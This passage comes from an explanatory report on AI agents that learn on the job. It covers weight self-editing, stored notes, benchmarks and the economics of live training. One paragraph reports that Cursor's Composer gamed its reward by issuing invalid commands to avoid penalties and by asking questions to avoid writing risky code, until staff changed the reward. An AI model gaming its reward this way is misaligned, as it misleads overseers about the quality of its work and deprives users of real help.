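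Fan and colleagues also asked the model to repair a damaged copy of itself. They had replaced eight rows of one matrix with very strong noise, and the copy could no longer solve any problems. The model found a weight 1,397 times the typical size in that matrix and limited the largest values there and in 19 other matrices. The copy then solved 33% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. It would have solved 55% if the model had changed only the damaged matrix, so the model found the fault but made unnecessary changes elsewhere. Weaker noise in the same rows hardly affected accuracy, but other harmful faults may be harder to spot than this one.

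### Working by day and editing at night

A second paper by much the same team, *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), applies the method to a simulated household. The agent is "embodied" in a text environment, not a physical robot. It reads a description of a room and types commands, such as to carry an alarm clock to a lamp. It works by day, and at night it examines its record, edits its weights and tests the result. It keeps an edit only if it also helps on practice tasks withheld from the agent all night.

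The agent found that it often reached the 512-token limit before choosing an action, which wasted the step. It identified a direction in its hidden states that separated short replies from cut-off ones and adjusted one set of weights in an early layer. The overnight run took 7.7 hours on one GPU. In thousands of episodes on tasks outside the agent's practice set, the share of wasted steps fell from 45.9% to 39.5% after the edit, and the share of tasks completed rose from 41.6% to 45.2%.

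Unlike in the mathematics sessions, each night began with the weights left by the previous night. The agent kept an edit on the second of four nights and withdrew its edits on the other three. The paper describes this as continual self-improvement without collapse, but one successful edit can't show whether improvements build on each other. The experiment does show that the agent could reject edits that didn't help, which the 9-billion-weight model in the mathematics experiment failed to do. The edit it kept reduced a bad habit, as in the mathematics experiment, but taught the agent nothing about any particular house.

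### Hundreds of updates in a row

An agent that stored one lesson every working day would make about 250 updates a year. Small losses add up over that many. If each update preserves a share $q$ of the system's earlier ability, then after $n$ updates the share left is

$$q^n$$

If each update removes 0.1% of what remains of an ability, 78% of the ability is left after 250 updates and 37% after 1,000. Actual losses could be smaller or larger, because some updates do no harm and others damage the same ability repeatedly.

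In Lin and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 facts, the 11% loss is about 0.012% per fact. If the loss compounded at that rate, 10,000 facts would leave 31% of the original score. The sparse method also caused much less forgetting than the alternatives over 1,824 short passages learned one at a time. These results are therefore still by far the most encouraging for long use. Self-distillation preserved skills better than ordinary fine-tuning, but that test covered only three tasks, and SCoL did badly over 100 passages. Cursor's updates to Composer don't settle the question either, because each one pools many users' sessions.

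Tests for damage also have to check individual answers, not only average accuracy. In one of Cho and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy on four old tasks rose by 0.05 percentage points, but 3.56% of the answers had gone from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. A company that checked only the average could miss that its invoice agent had stopped reading one important supplier's form.

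One way to prevent losses from building up is to save the lessons outside the model and retrain the original weights on the whole collection each time. SEAL's results support this, since training on 200 passages together raised its score by 11 points. But when Wang and colleagues trained an adapter on all 100 passages together, it scored 26.5%, slightly less than a model with no training. They suspect that training on statements doesn't prepare a model well for questions. Self-distillation on questions might reduce this problem.

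For the invoice agent, this would mean keeping the clerk's corrections on file and using them to retrain the same original model every month. Each run would cost more as the file grew. But when the supplier repaired its form, the company could leave the correction for that form out of the next run instead of searching for it in billions of weights.

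## Can notes and long context replace changes to the weights?

A company that keeps the clerk's corrections on file could let its invoice agent read them instead of retraining the agent. Lambert and Amodei expect this kind of learning to achieve a lot, and it avoids the damage that repeated weight updates do to a network. In 2026, several teams tested it by giving agents long series of tasks and comparing them with identical agents that started each task from scratch.

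### From an episode to a note

An agent that learns without changing its weights records each episode, which is everything it saw and did during one task, and draws a lesson from it. It stores the lesson and retrieves it when a similar task comes up. If the lesson turns out to be incomplete or wrong, the agent should revise or delete it.

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, present a system that goes through most of this cycle without help from people. Its memory starts empty, and the tasks arrive one at a time. For each task:

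1. The system looks for past tasks that are close in meaning to the new one and adds the notes from those tasks to the agent's instructions.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A language model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded, without an answer key.
4. A language model writes several notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. After a success the notes describe what worked, and after a failure they describe what to avoid.
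5. The system adds the notes to its collection.

The main test was WebArena, a set of almost 700 tasks on websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. These are the percentages of tasks completed, with a rival system that stores only the steps of successful attempts:

| Model | No memory | Successful steps only | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
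| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

With the notes, Gemini 2.5 Flash also took fewer steps per task, 8.3 instead of 9.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on a set of software bugs rose from 54.0% to 57.4%.

On the shopping tasks, adding notes from failures to notes from successes raised the success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%. The rival system, which stores lists of steps, got worse when it included failures, because a list doesn't show which step was the mistake. Attempting the same task several times also helped, because the model could compare the attempts before writing its notes. When the agent tried each shopping task five times and kept its best attempt, it completed 55.1% with memory and 42.2% without.

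The judge labeled only 72.7% of the episodes correctly. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality and found little difference in results between 70% and 90% accuracy, although a perfect judge gave the best results. That is encouraging, because agents often overrate their own work. But the simulated errors were random, whereas a real judge may make the same mistake every time and fill the memory with the same wrong lesson.

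There is less evidence that the notes help with unfamiliar work. On the 29 tasks that involved more than one website, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved four with the notes and three without them. The system also never deletes anything. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept that part simple, but an invoice agent that ran for years would collect rules about forms that no longer exist.

### Compressing a document into a cartridge

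Notes leave things out, and keeping full documents in context takes a lot of memory. When a language model reads a text, every layer calculates a key and a value for each token and stores them for use in processing later tokens. A medium-sized model might store about 65,000 numbers per token, or 131 kilobytes, so an accounting manual of 100,000 tokens would occupy 13 gigabytes of a GPU's memory.

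*Cartridges* (2025) describes a way to replace all those keys and values with a much smaller set, which the developer trains in advance. The model first writes practice questions about the document. One of the prompts asks for a fact that appears only there, such as a name or a date. Another asks for a question that combines the document with outside knowledge, such as when the companies it lists as acquired were founded. Training then adjusts the small set $Z$, with the model's weights frozen, to reduce

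$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid D, x_{<t}) \,\big\|\, P(\cdot \mid Z, x_{<t})\big)$$

where $D$ is the document, $x_{<t}$ is the conversation so far, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. At zero, the model answers with the cartridge exactly as it would with the whole document in front of it. If $Z$ takes the space of 2,000 tokens, the manual shrinks from 13 gigabytes to about a quarter of a gigabyte.

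Self-distillation uses the same method to move an example into the weights. A cartridge instead stores the result in a separate file, which a company can load for one job and delete when it goes out of date. But nobody can read a cartridge, and correcting one sentence means training it again. It would work much better for the accounting manual than for a stream of corrections from the clerk.

### Separating learning from starting ability

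A strong model can do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from it. To remove this effect, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run every system twice on the same tasks. In one run it keeps its experience, and in the other it starts afresh each time. The gain, as a share of the improvement that was possible, is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{kept}} - \bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}}$$

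where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible one. A system that averages 0.2 out of 1 from a fresh start and 0.4 with experience has a gain of 25%.

The benchmark has six series of tasks, each with hidden regularities that a model can't know from its training. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents in some tables and dollars in others. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more if it uses fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames the tables, which makes some of what the agent has learned wrong. The other five series involve poker against an opponent with exploitable habits, radio signals, sales forecasts, patient survival and a shared codebase.

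These are some of the results, with the average cost of one run through all six series:

| System | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history in context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| GPT-5.4 with a searchable memory | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4, full history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
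| GPT-5.4 with a playbook (Agentic Context Engineering) | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 with a notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

The best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement, and it used the simplest method, which was to leave everything in the context window. The margins of error are several points, so the order of the top systems is uncertain. But the more elaborate memory systems clearly didn't beat this simple method, and the most expensive was among the worst. Learning was easiest to see in the sales forecasting task and the radio signals task, where the agent had to remember transmitters that had gone quiet. The agents learned hardly anything in the poker, codebase and patient-survival tasks.

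None of the systems changed its weights, so the benchmark doesn't yet have results that compare weight updates with notes. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page also lacked newer models in late November 2026. It still listed the same 12 systems, all running models from the spring or earlier.

A benchmark of this kind depends heavily on how its tasks relate to one another. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) build series in which a later task can reuse part of an earlier solution, some of its evidence or its workflow, and compare them with ordinary series that don't guarantee this. The tasks cover programming, research and language. Different memory designs were hard to tell apart on the ordinary series and much easier to tell apart on the controlled series.

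Memory may show no benefit on an ordinary series of tasks because the series contains little to reuse. A large benefit on a series built for reuse may overstate what an agent would gain in an office. Shu and colleagues found that gains on ordinary series and on new tasks were often small, and that memory sometimes made agents worse. Invoices from one supplier have much in common, so the invoice agent is more likely than most to benefit from memory.

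### Faster work, similar results

Later studies use newer models, and they mostly find that experience makes agents quicker. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents series of small research problems in machine learning, with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its session and files from problem to problem, and the other started afresh. To measure speed and quality together, Qin and colleagues average the score of the best solution so far over the whole time allowed:

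$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B \max_{j:\,t_j \le t} r_j \, dt$$

Here $B$ is the time limit, $r_j$ is the score of solution $j$, and $t_j$ is the time when the agent finds it. A solution with a score of 0.8 counts for 0.64 if the agent finds it after 6 minutes and 0.40 if the agent finds it after 15.

Experience raised this measure for every agent. Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each gained about 21 points out of 100, while Claude Opus 5 gained 7.5, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 6.1 and GPT-5.4 gained 3. The experienced agents' average lead shrank from 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit to 1.2 at the deadline. The final solutions of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than a point worse with experience than without. Most of the comparisons come from a single pair of runs. The final lead may also have been small because 30 minutes was enough for an agent without experience to get about as far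 as anyone could on these problems.

Qin and colleagues also tested the notes separately from the rest of the session by giving agents relevant notes, notes shuffled between tasks, or no notes. The relevant notes changed where the agents began and how they searched, but didn't consistently improve the final solutions. An agent can therefore store sensible lessons in its scaffold and benefit little from them, because storing experience and using it are separate abilities.

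*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary tasks not designed for learning. In one test, agents handled up to 20 requests in a row on a simulated phone with email, a calendar and contacts. In the other, they fixed up to 40 problems in one codebase. The agents wrote 20% to 60% fewer tokens than in fresh sessions, partly because they inspected fewer files and reused their own scripts. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded about as often as in fresh sessions, while DeepSeek v4 Pro's success rate fell by 5.9 percentage points. Even the models with steady averages became less consistent. The share of tasks solved in every repeated run fell in eight of nine combinations of model and test.

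The test closest to office work is *Continual Learning Exam* (2026). More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of assignments for 89 occupations. Each series has five levels, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the series. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex passed 33.2% of the levels. Across 17 systems, feedback on a failed attempt and one chance to revise it added a median of 5.3 points.

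These figures alone don't show how much the agents learned. Suppose an agent has the same chance $p$ of passing every level it reaches. It then finishes a share $p^5$ of the series and passes

$$\frac{p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5}{5}$$

of the levels. With $p = 0.75$, those shares are 24% and 46%, very close to what Opus 5 achieved. An agent that never improved would get about the same result, unless the later levels are harder, in which case holding steady might itself require learning. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields, reports that working through them in order usually helps, but by very different amounts depending on the model and the field.

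### How stored lessons go wrong

Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, argue that storing knowledge in notes moves the problem of forgetting without solving it. New notes don't overwrite old ones, but a search returns only a few notes and the context window has limited room. Old and new notes therefore compete for space, and a useful note that is left out doesn't help the system.

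They had an agent practise on 200 tasks of one kind and then 200 of another, and tested it on the second kind. In a simulated household, the first tasks were to put an object somewhere and the later ones were to put a clean object somewhere. In a grid world, the first tasks were a mixture, such as opening a door, and the later ones were to find an object. One version of the agent stored full records of its attempts, while the other stored short lessons. These are its success rates on the second kind of task:

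| World and memory | No practice | Practice on these tasks only | Practice on the other kind first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, full records | 54.0 | 80.5 | 71.0 |
| Household, short lessons | 54.0 | 65.5 | 72.0 |
| Grid, full records | 49.0 | 53.5 | 46.0 |
| Grid, short lessons | 49.0 | 46.0 | 55.0 |

Full records help a lot when the same task returns, but they can mislead the agent on other tasks. For example, a record of putting a plate on a shelf looks relevant to putting a clean plate on a shelf, but it leaves out the washing. The records did the most harm on household tasks that the agent couldn't do without memory, where success dropped by 26 points, because the agent relied on them most when it had no method of its own. Short lessons helped less on repeated tasks but were safer on others. An invoice agent would probably benefit from both a record of the exact entry for Monday's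 supplier and a general lesson to check number formats for other suppliers.

Dividing notes more finely doesn't necessarily help the search. In the grid world, repeated tasks of finding an object produced many nearly identical lessons, so when each was stored separately, the search had no basis for choosing among them. In the other order, separate lessons increased the benefit of earlier practice from 9 points to 15, but the agent with separate lessons still finished lower. It rose from 32% to 47%, while the agent with bundled lessons rose from 46% to 55%. A system that starts badly has more to gain, so the gains in *Continual Learning Bench* also need to be read alongside the rewards. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had a respectable gain, but its final performance was only slightly better than GPT-5.4's with no experience.

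Some lessons contain an assumption that the agent never wrote down. Froger and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a script to fetch contacts ten at a time and stop at 130. The script stayed in its home directory, so the agent reused it in later tasks, including any that needed more than 130 contacts. Over 1,574 runs, scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked they had everything. The agents may have written sloppier scripts for harder tasks, which would explain part of the gap. Still, an agent without memory would have to make this kind of error afresh each time.

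Other lessons were right when the agent stored them but later became outdated. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) points out that a stored procedure can be relevant to a task and still depend on something that is no longer true. A search by meaning can't detect this. After the supplier fixes its form, the note about swapped labels is still the best match for a new invoice from that supplier.

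Agents are slow to correct a wrong note, even when they get feedback. Asawa and colleagues often saw systems keep an early wrong conclusion after being told that the resulting answers were wrong. In the patient-survival tasks, misleading correlations seem to have kept every system from finding the real pattern.

An agent can also stop looking for a better lesson once it has one that works well enough. *Agentic Computational Algebra* (2026) tested agents on series of related equation systems. Remembering a useful way to rewrite the equations reduced the total work. But the agents settled on partial simplifications and kept reusing them, and they remained much slower than a solver that knew the full structure.

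### Checking a lesson before storing it

The obvious precaution is to test a lesson before the agent relies on it. In *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), a separate curator decides what enters a business agent's long-term memory. The curator has read-only tools for looking things up in the company's systems. For the invoice agent, a curator could open the supplier's last ten invoices and check whether the labels were swapped on all of them, which would distinguish a faulty form from a clerk's mistake. The agent doing the work gets no extra tools, so any improvement comes from better evidence behind the notes.

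MemProbe, the memory design that Shu and colleagues built to diagnose these problems, also filters out unreliable experiences before it stores insights and skills. Both methods resemble the test that EvoHeir runs on new weights before accepting them, and a note takes much less work to test. But it is hard to write the right test. The contacts script, for example, would have passed a test with 80 contacts.

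An agent that checks a note when storing it cannot know that the supplier will repair its form in March. The agent could include the date and the supporting evidence, so that it knows what to recheck before using the note. This adds a little work to every invoice, and the agents in Froger and colleagues' tests saved effort partly by skipping work of this kind.

### Long context against weight changes

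Keeping everything in the context window gets expensive quickly. If each task adds $L$ tokens and the model has all the earlier tasks in view, then over $N$ tasks it processes

$$L\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

tokens of old material. For 40 tasks of 10,000 tokens, that is 7.8 million tokens of history and only 400,000 of new work. Reusing the stored keys and values makes the rereading cheaper, but the total still grows with the square of the number of tasks. Fetching 2,000 tokens of notes for each task would take 80,000 tokens in all. A change to the weights costs more at the start and then adds nothing to the length of later tasks, so it makes most sense for a lesson that the agent needs constantly.

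The usable capacity of a long context is also smaller than its advertised size. Froger and colleagues expanded the window in the coding test from 200,000 tokens to a million, so that sessions could keep up to 900,000 tokens of history in full instead of summarizing it. Every model did worse. Compared with fresh sessions, GPT-5.4 lost 4.3 points, Opus 4.6 lost 7.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 15.1. In the phone test, a very small window of 32,000 tokens forced frequent summaries and also lowered accuracy, by 2 to 12 points even on single tasks.

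This seems to contradict *Continual Learning Bench*, where the full history did best, probably because Asawa and colleagues designed their series so that old experience would be useful. A long record of unrelated repairs mostly gets in the way. The result casts some doubt on Amodei's hope of a window that holds 100 million words. He blamed such problems on engineering and may be right, but models from 2026 still had them.

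Changes to text are far easier to undo than changes to weights, but an error in a note may have spread before anyone finds and deletes the note. An agent that treated the 130-contact list as complete could have written reports and further notes that depend on it.

Many jobs need several lessons at once, and the more they need, the less likely a searchable memory is to find them all. If a search finds each note 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all of five notes 59% of the time and all of ten only 35%. Putting everything in the context window avoids the search, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's objection that a frozen network can't build many unfamiliar ideas on one another while it reads. The patient-survival tasks come closest to testing this, because the agent has to combine evidence from studies that define their variables differently. Every system failed, but none could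 change its weights, so nobody knows whether changing them would have helped.

Few studies compare the two methods on the same material, and most of those use small models. In the self-distillation experiment on natural disasters, giving the model the right article was only about two points better than training. But the researchers supplied the correct article every time, and a real search would sometimes miss it. SCoL's updates did about as well as keeping a whole long document in the context window. In *S3Gym*'s games, training did better than providing the full history in some cases and much worse in others. The clearest result in favor of changing weights comes from HOPE, which kept two new languages apart when ordinary in-context learning lost nearly everything it had gained.

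Notes do about as well as weight changes for facts that fit easily in the context window, and they are easier to correct. The case for changing the weights gets stronger as the material grows and its parts depend more on one another, but it rests on a handful of small experiments and on Byrnes's argument.

### Training a model to use its own history

A model can also be trained to use notes, which puts the skill in the weights while the notes stay outside them. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposed this training, and Froger and colleagues have tried a version of it. They started Muse Glimmer-30B, a model with 30 billion weights, from a frozen session of about 100,000 tokens in which it had already attempted many tasks and failed most of them. The model then did six more tasks. Reinforcement learning rewarded its work on each task based on the results of that task and the ones after it, so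 if the model wrote a careless script that spoiled a later task, it received less reward for the task in which it wrote the script.

People wrote the practice tasks, all for the simulated phone, but the improvement carried over to the coding test, which used different tools. The model scored 21.9 points lower in long coding sessions than in fresh ones after ordinary training on single tasks, and 6.0 points lower after training inside long sessions. It still used about half as many tokens in long sessions as in fresh ones, but it spent an average of 2.7 turns per task testing its work, compared with about 1.1 before.

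The training reduced the harm from long sessions, but they still hurt this model a little, so experience isn't yet an advantage. Even so, a developer could do such training once, before release, for every customer. The lessons about particular suppliers would stay in text, where a clerk can find the one about swapped labels and delete it in March.

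## Will valuable work pay for systems that learn on the job?

Learning on the job costs money, whether it goes on training runs, longer contexts or checks on an agent's notes. The economic argument is that companies will pay because an agent that learns is worth much more to them. It has five steps:

1. Most paid work has quirks that people learn by doing it.
2. An agent that learns those quirks needs less supervision, and its user doesn't pay twice for the same solution.
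3. Companies therefore prefer agents that learn, so developers who offer them win customers.
4. Developers and investors expect this, so they spend money on such agents before the agents work well.
5. The spending makes the agents better.

Herd makes the first two points in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, and he thinks even limited success would attract more funding. A commenter on the post suggests that the lack of lasting memory is probably the only thing preventing "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that a company could take on like remote employees. Herd replied that he had this incentive in mind, but he thinks large incentives begin long before a system can learn any job.

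Patel notes that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thinks companies would spend trillions on AI that was equally capable. He also expects such AI to be easier to hire and train than a person. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer could copy an AI that had already done well instead of hiring someone whose ability was uncertain.

Much of the saving would come from reduced supervision. Suppose the invoice agent handles 300 invoices a day, and a clerk who costs $30 an hour spends a minute checking each one (these numbers are invented). The checking costs $150 a day. If the agent learned the job well enough for the clerk to check only one invoice in ten, the cost would fall to $15 a day, saving about $34,000 over 250 working days. But if the agent learned many quirks and still made errors that the clerk couldn't predict, the clerk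 would have to keep checking everything, and the company would save almost nothing.

### Memory as a selling point

Developers started selling memory before it worked well. When OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to past chats in April 2025, a commenter on Herd's post first wondered whether OpenAI was fine-tuning a model for each user, but later concluded that ChatGPT was searching old chats and reading a written summary of the user. ChatGPT either had access to something from another session or didn't, and it seemed to draw on only a few sessions at a time. Fine-tuning would probably have left vaguer traces of all the recent sessions.

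The same commenter hadn't noticed any clear, large benefit from the feature. OpenAI kept working on it anyway, and the 2026 version revises its own memories. This fits the fourth step of the argument but is weaker evidence for the third, because people buy memory as part of a much larger product, and sales don't show how much they value the memory. ChatGPT and Claude both have the feature, so it gives neither much advantage over the other.

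Memory can also make a product worse. Jessy Lin co-founded Engram, a start-up that trains separate models for separate teams. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, Sequoia Capital's interview with Engram's founders, Lin objects to ChatGPT carrying memories between work and private life. Lin's example is a chatbot that recommends bed sheets because the user trained a model on a GPU last week.

### What Cursor gains from live training

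Cursor goes beyond memory and trains Composer's weights on its customers' reactions, producing a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues explain that simulated practice wasn't enough because a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer, who changes their mind, gives vague instructions and gets annoyed. Cursor first tried live training on Tab, its code-completion feature, and found it very effective.

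Jackson and colleagues published A/B test results for Composer 1.5 in March 2026. A/B tests give different versions of a product to different users at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in the customer's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response times fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, users who had kept 80 of every 100 edits would now keep about 82.

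These gains are worthwhile for a company with many customers, and they are more relevant than a benchmark score because they come from real work. But they are small, and Jackson and colleagues don't report how many updates produced them. An edit can stay in the code because nobody has noticed its flaws. The measures are also close to the behaviour that Cursor rewards, so the model may have learned partly to score well on them without doing better work.

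Composer has found ways to game its reward. It issued invalid commands to avoid penalties, and it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed that Composer was editing less and less, and they changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues regard each exploit as a bug report, since real users complain when a model games its reward, while a simulated test produces no such complaints. The complaints help only while somebody is watching for them.

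*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an index of coding agents and second for cost per task. We can't attribute much of this success to live training without further evidence, because the developers also gave the model extra pretraining on code and a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning.

Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would bring it closer to an employee who learns one workplace. The difficulty is the amount of feedback. To detect a difference $d$ between two success rates near $p$, a common rule of thumb requires about

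$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

attempts with each version. With $p = 0.8$ and an improvement of 1.8 percentage points, $n$ is about 7,900. A team of ten programmers who each receive 50 edits a day would need more than six weeks to learn whether one update of this size had helped. Cursor can find out within hours because it pools its customers.

Feedback may also become rarer as agents do more valuable work. Users now react to most of Composer's edits within an hour, but an agent that works alone on a long task might hear from its user only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be clearer, because the user is judging a finished piece of work. Even so, the large batches that Composer's training needs will be harder to collect.

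### Funding before results

Investors have also begun to fund systems that learn on the job. Noeri, founded in 2026 by the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, raised $110 million, the largest of the recent rounds (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*; Wheatley, 2026, *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve*). Graphon Labs, which is building a lasting memory for agents, raised $35 million (Dina, 2026, *Graphon Labs raises $35m Series A to stop AI agents forgetting*).

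Trajectory offers a platform for companies to train models on data from their own products. *Trajectory raises $45M Series A for a self-serve post-training platform*, an article on the website TrustList, reports that the round valued the company at $300 million. TrustList is not an established news outlet, so this figure is less certain than the others.

Oak Lab, Sutton and Javed's company, announced a funding round in November 2026 but did not disclose the amount (Nichols, 2026, *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*). Its plan is less commercial than the others. Oak Lab hopes to build an agent that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a few light bulbs use (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*).

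| Company | What it is building | Money raised in its recent round |
|---|---|---|
| Noeri | A system that improves a company's AI tools, instructions and models | $110 million |
| Trajectory | A platform for training models on a company's own data | $45 million |
| Graphon Labs | Lasting memory for agents | $35 million |
| Oak Lab | Agents that learn from their own experience | Undisclosed |

Investors are therefore funding the idea, as we would expect from the argument, but the four rounds are not independent judgements that it will work. Sequoia Capital led Trajectory's round and co-led Oak Lab's. Nvidia invested in both Noeri and Trajectory, and it sells chips used for training, so it may gain from the extra training even if the start-ups fail. Venture investors also expect many of their companies to fail and rely on a few large successes, so a round like Noeri's shows that they consider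 success possible and very valuable, but not necessarily likely.

### Who chooses what the money teaches

Most of this money pays for learning that people still direct. Noeri's system studies a company's data and working methods and proposes changes, such as rewriting an instruction, adding a tool, switching the model that handles one step or retraining a model. It explains each proposal, and a person accepts or rejects it, much as programmers review each other's code. The system therefore helps notice what to change, which is more than Composer does.

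That may be a good way to divide the work, since models are poor at judging their own mistakes. But if the clerk had to review five proposed changes a day at ten minutes each, the reviews would use 50 minutes of the time that learning was supposed to save. The reviews would take less time if most proposals were good enough to approve in seconds, or if the company let the system make minor changes by itself.

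Engram's founders want to leave more of the choice to training. Its other co-founder, Dan Biderman, says that Engram uses as few hand-written rules as possible about which data to keep, because people see a lot of rubbish and still learn sensibly. He also says that how to divide information between the weights and notes is an unsolved problem. For example, a hotel room number from last year should probably stay in a note, but a password in daily use might be worth storing in the weights.

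Investors who want to back fully self-directed learning have few companies to choose from. Oak Lab's agents would come closest to choosing for themselves what to learn, but the company is only a few months old. Trajectory's customers run its platform, so their engineers presumably make most of those decisions.

### Simulated jobs

The leading laboratories spend far more on teaching skills in advance than the $190 million that Noeri, Trajectory and Graphon Labs raised between them. In his December 2025 essay, Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, where AI systems learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He quotes Beren Millidge's estimate that laboratories have spent billions of dollars on doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and example answers.

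Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in spending money to teach them Excel beforehand, since people don't rehearse every program they might need. If they won't, he thinks human-level AI is not close. He infers from these purchases that the laboratories expect models to remain poor at learning new work. He adds that a laboratory that only wanted to automate AI research wouldn't need to teach its models to make a consultant's slides.

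Investors still support this approach. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices where AI agents learn* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a start-up that builds simulated jobs for agents. Its backers include Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division.

Laboratories' spending on practice environments is evidence that models won't learn on the job within the next few months, but it is only weak evidence about whether they will by 2028, because an environment can pay for itself quickly. If one costs $1 million and brings in $200,000 a month by making the current model better at spreadsheets, it pays for itself in five months. A laboratory would still buy it even if it expected models to learn spreadsheets by themselves in two years.

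Teaching a skill once can also be cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but objects that most jobs also depend on knowledge that belongs to one company, as the biologist's work with macrophages did. A sensible developer might therefore pay for both, teaching general skills before release and letting copies learn local ones afterwards.

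Practice environments could even help models learn on the job. An agent that trains in thousands of simulated offices might get better at adapting to an unfamiliar one, just as Froger and colleagues' model got better at long coding sessions after training on long phone sessions. If so, some of the spending that Patel counts against learning on the job is helping to develop it. Developers could test this by checking whether models trained in more environments need fewer attempts to learn a new one.

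Biderman's less technical explanation for the laboratories' priorities is that they first want a single general model that is extremely good at mathematics and code, and that the way to get it is more data, computation and reinforcement learning. In Biderman's view, memory and continual learning are mostly a product effort for them at present. Engram has an obvious interest in saying that larger rivals are neglecting its subject, but the description fits what those rivals sell.

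### The cost of separate weights

A company that serves one model to everybody can send each request to any available machine. Separate weights for each customer make this much harder. A commenter on Herd's post says this is why OpenAI was almost certainly not fine-tuning a model for each user.

Suppose 100 customers each need one GPU for 5% of the day, at random times. If each customer has its own model on its own GPU, the developer needs 100 GPUs, each idle 95% of the time. If all the customers share one model, they can also share GPUs, and 11 are enough more than 99% of the time. Separate models therefore need about nine times as many GPUs for the same work.

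Storage is a problem too. Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, so a full copy takes about a terabyte at one byte per weight, and copies for 1,000 customers would take about a petabyte. An adapter might take 1% of the space of a full copy, or about ten gigabytes per customer. A developer can copy a file that size to another machine, so the commenter was too pessimistic in thinking that even an adapter would tie a user to one machine. But moving and loading the file still takes time and memory.

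Engram relies on adapters and argues that they save more than they cost. A general agent has to search and reread a company's files for each question, whereas an agent that has trained on them already knows much of the answer. Biderman claims that this can reduce the number of tokens by a factor of 100. If training and storing a team's adapter costs $C$ a month, it pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{C}{c_{\text{reading}} - c_{\text{trained}}}$$

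questions a month, where $c_{\text{reading}}$ is the cost of a question when the agent rereads the files and $c_{\text{trained}}$ is the cost when it doesn't.

At Composer 2.5's standard price of $0.50 per million input tokens, reading 100,000 tokens costs 5 cents and reading 1,000 costs 0.05 cents. If $C$ is $500, an invented figure, the adapter breaks even at about 10,100 questions, or ten a day from each of 50 people over about 20 working days. If the agent can reuse stored calculations for all 100,000 tokens, their price falls to $0.20 per million and the break-even point rises to about 25,600 questions. Jessy Lin agrees that such reuse solves part of the problem, but argues that a model that has only looked things up can't notice connections nobody asked it to search for.

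The saving would be larger with a more expensive model, but Engram needs access to a model's weights, and the developers of the most expensive models keep theirs private. Engram could partner with those developers, but using open models is easier for now. A customer may therefore have to choose between a weaker model trained on the company's information and a stronger one that needs that information in its prompt.

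For the invoice agent, the savings on tokens would be minor. Reading 100,000 tokens for each of 300 invoices costs $15 a day, compared with $150 for the clerk's checking. A company that spends ten times as much on supervision as on tokens would gain more from an agent it could trust than from one that used fewer tokens. Jessy Lin nevertheless describes the cost of running agents as the immediate concern for customers, and that cost is much easier to measure than the cost of supervision.

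### Customers' secrets

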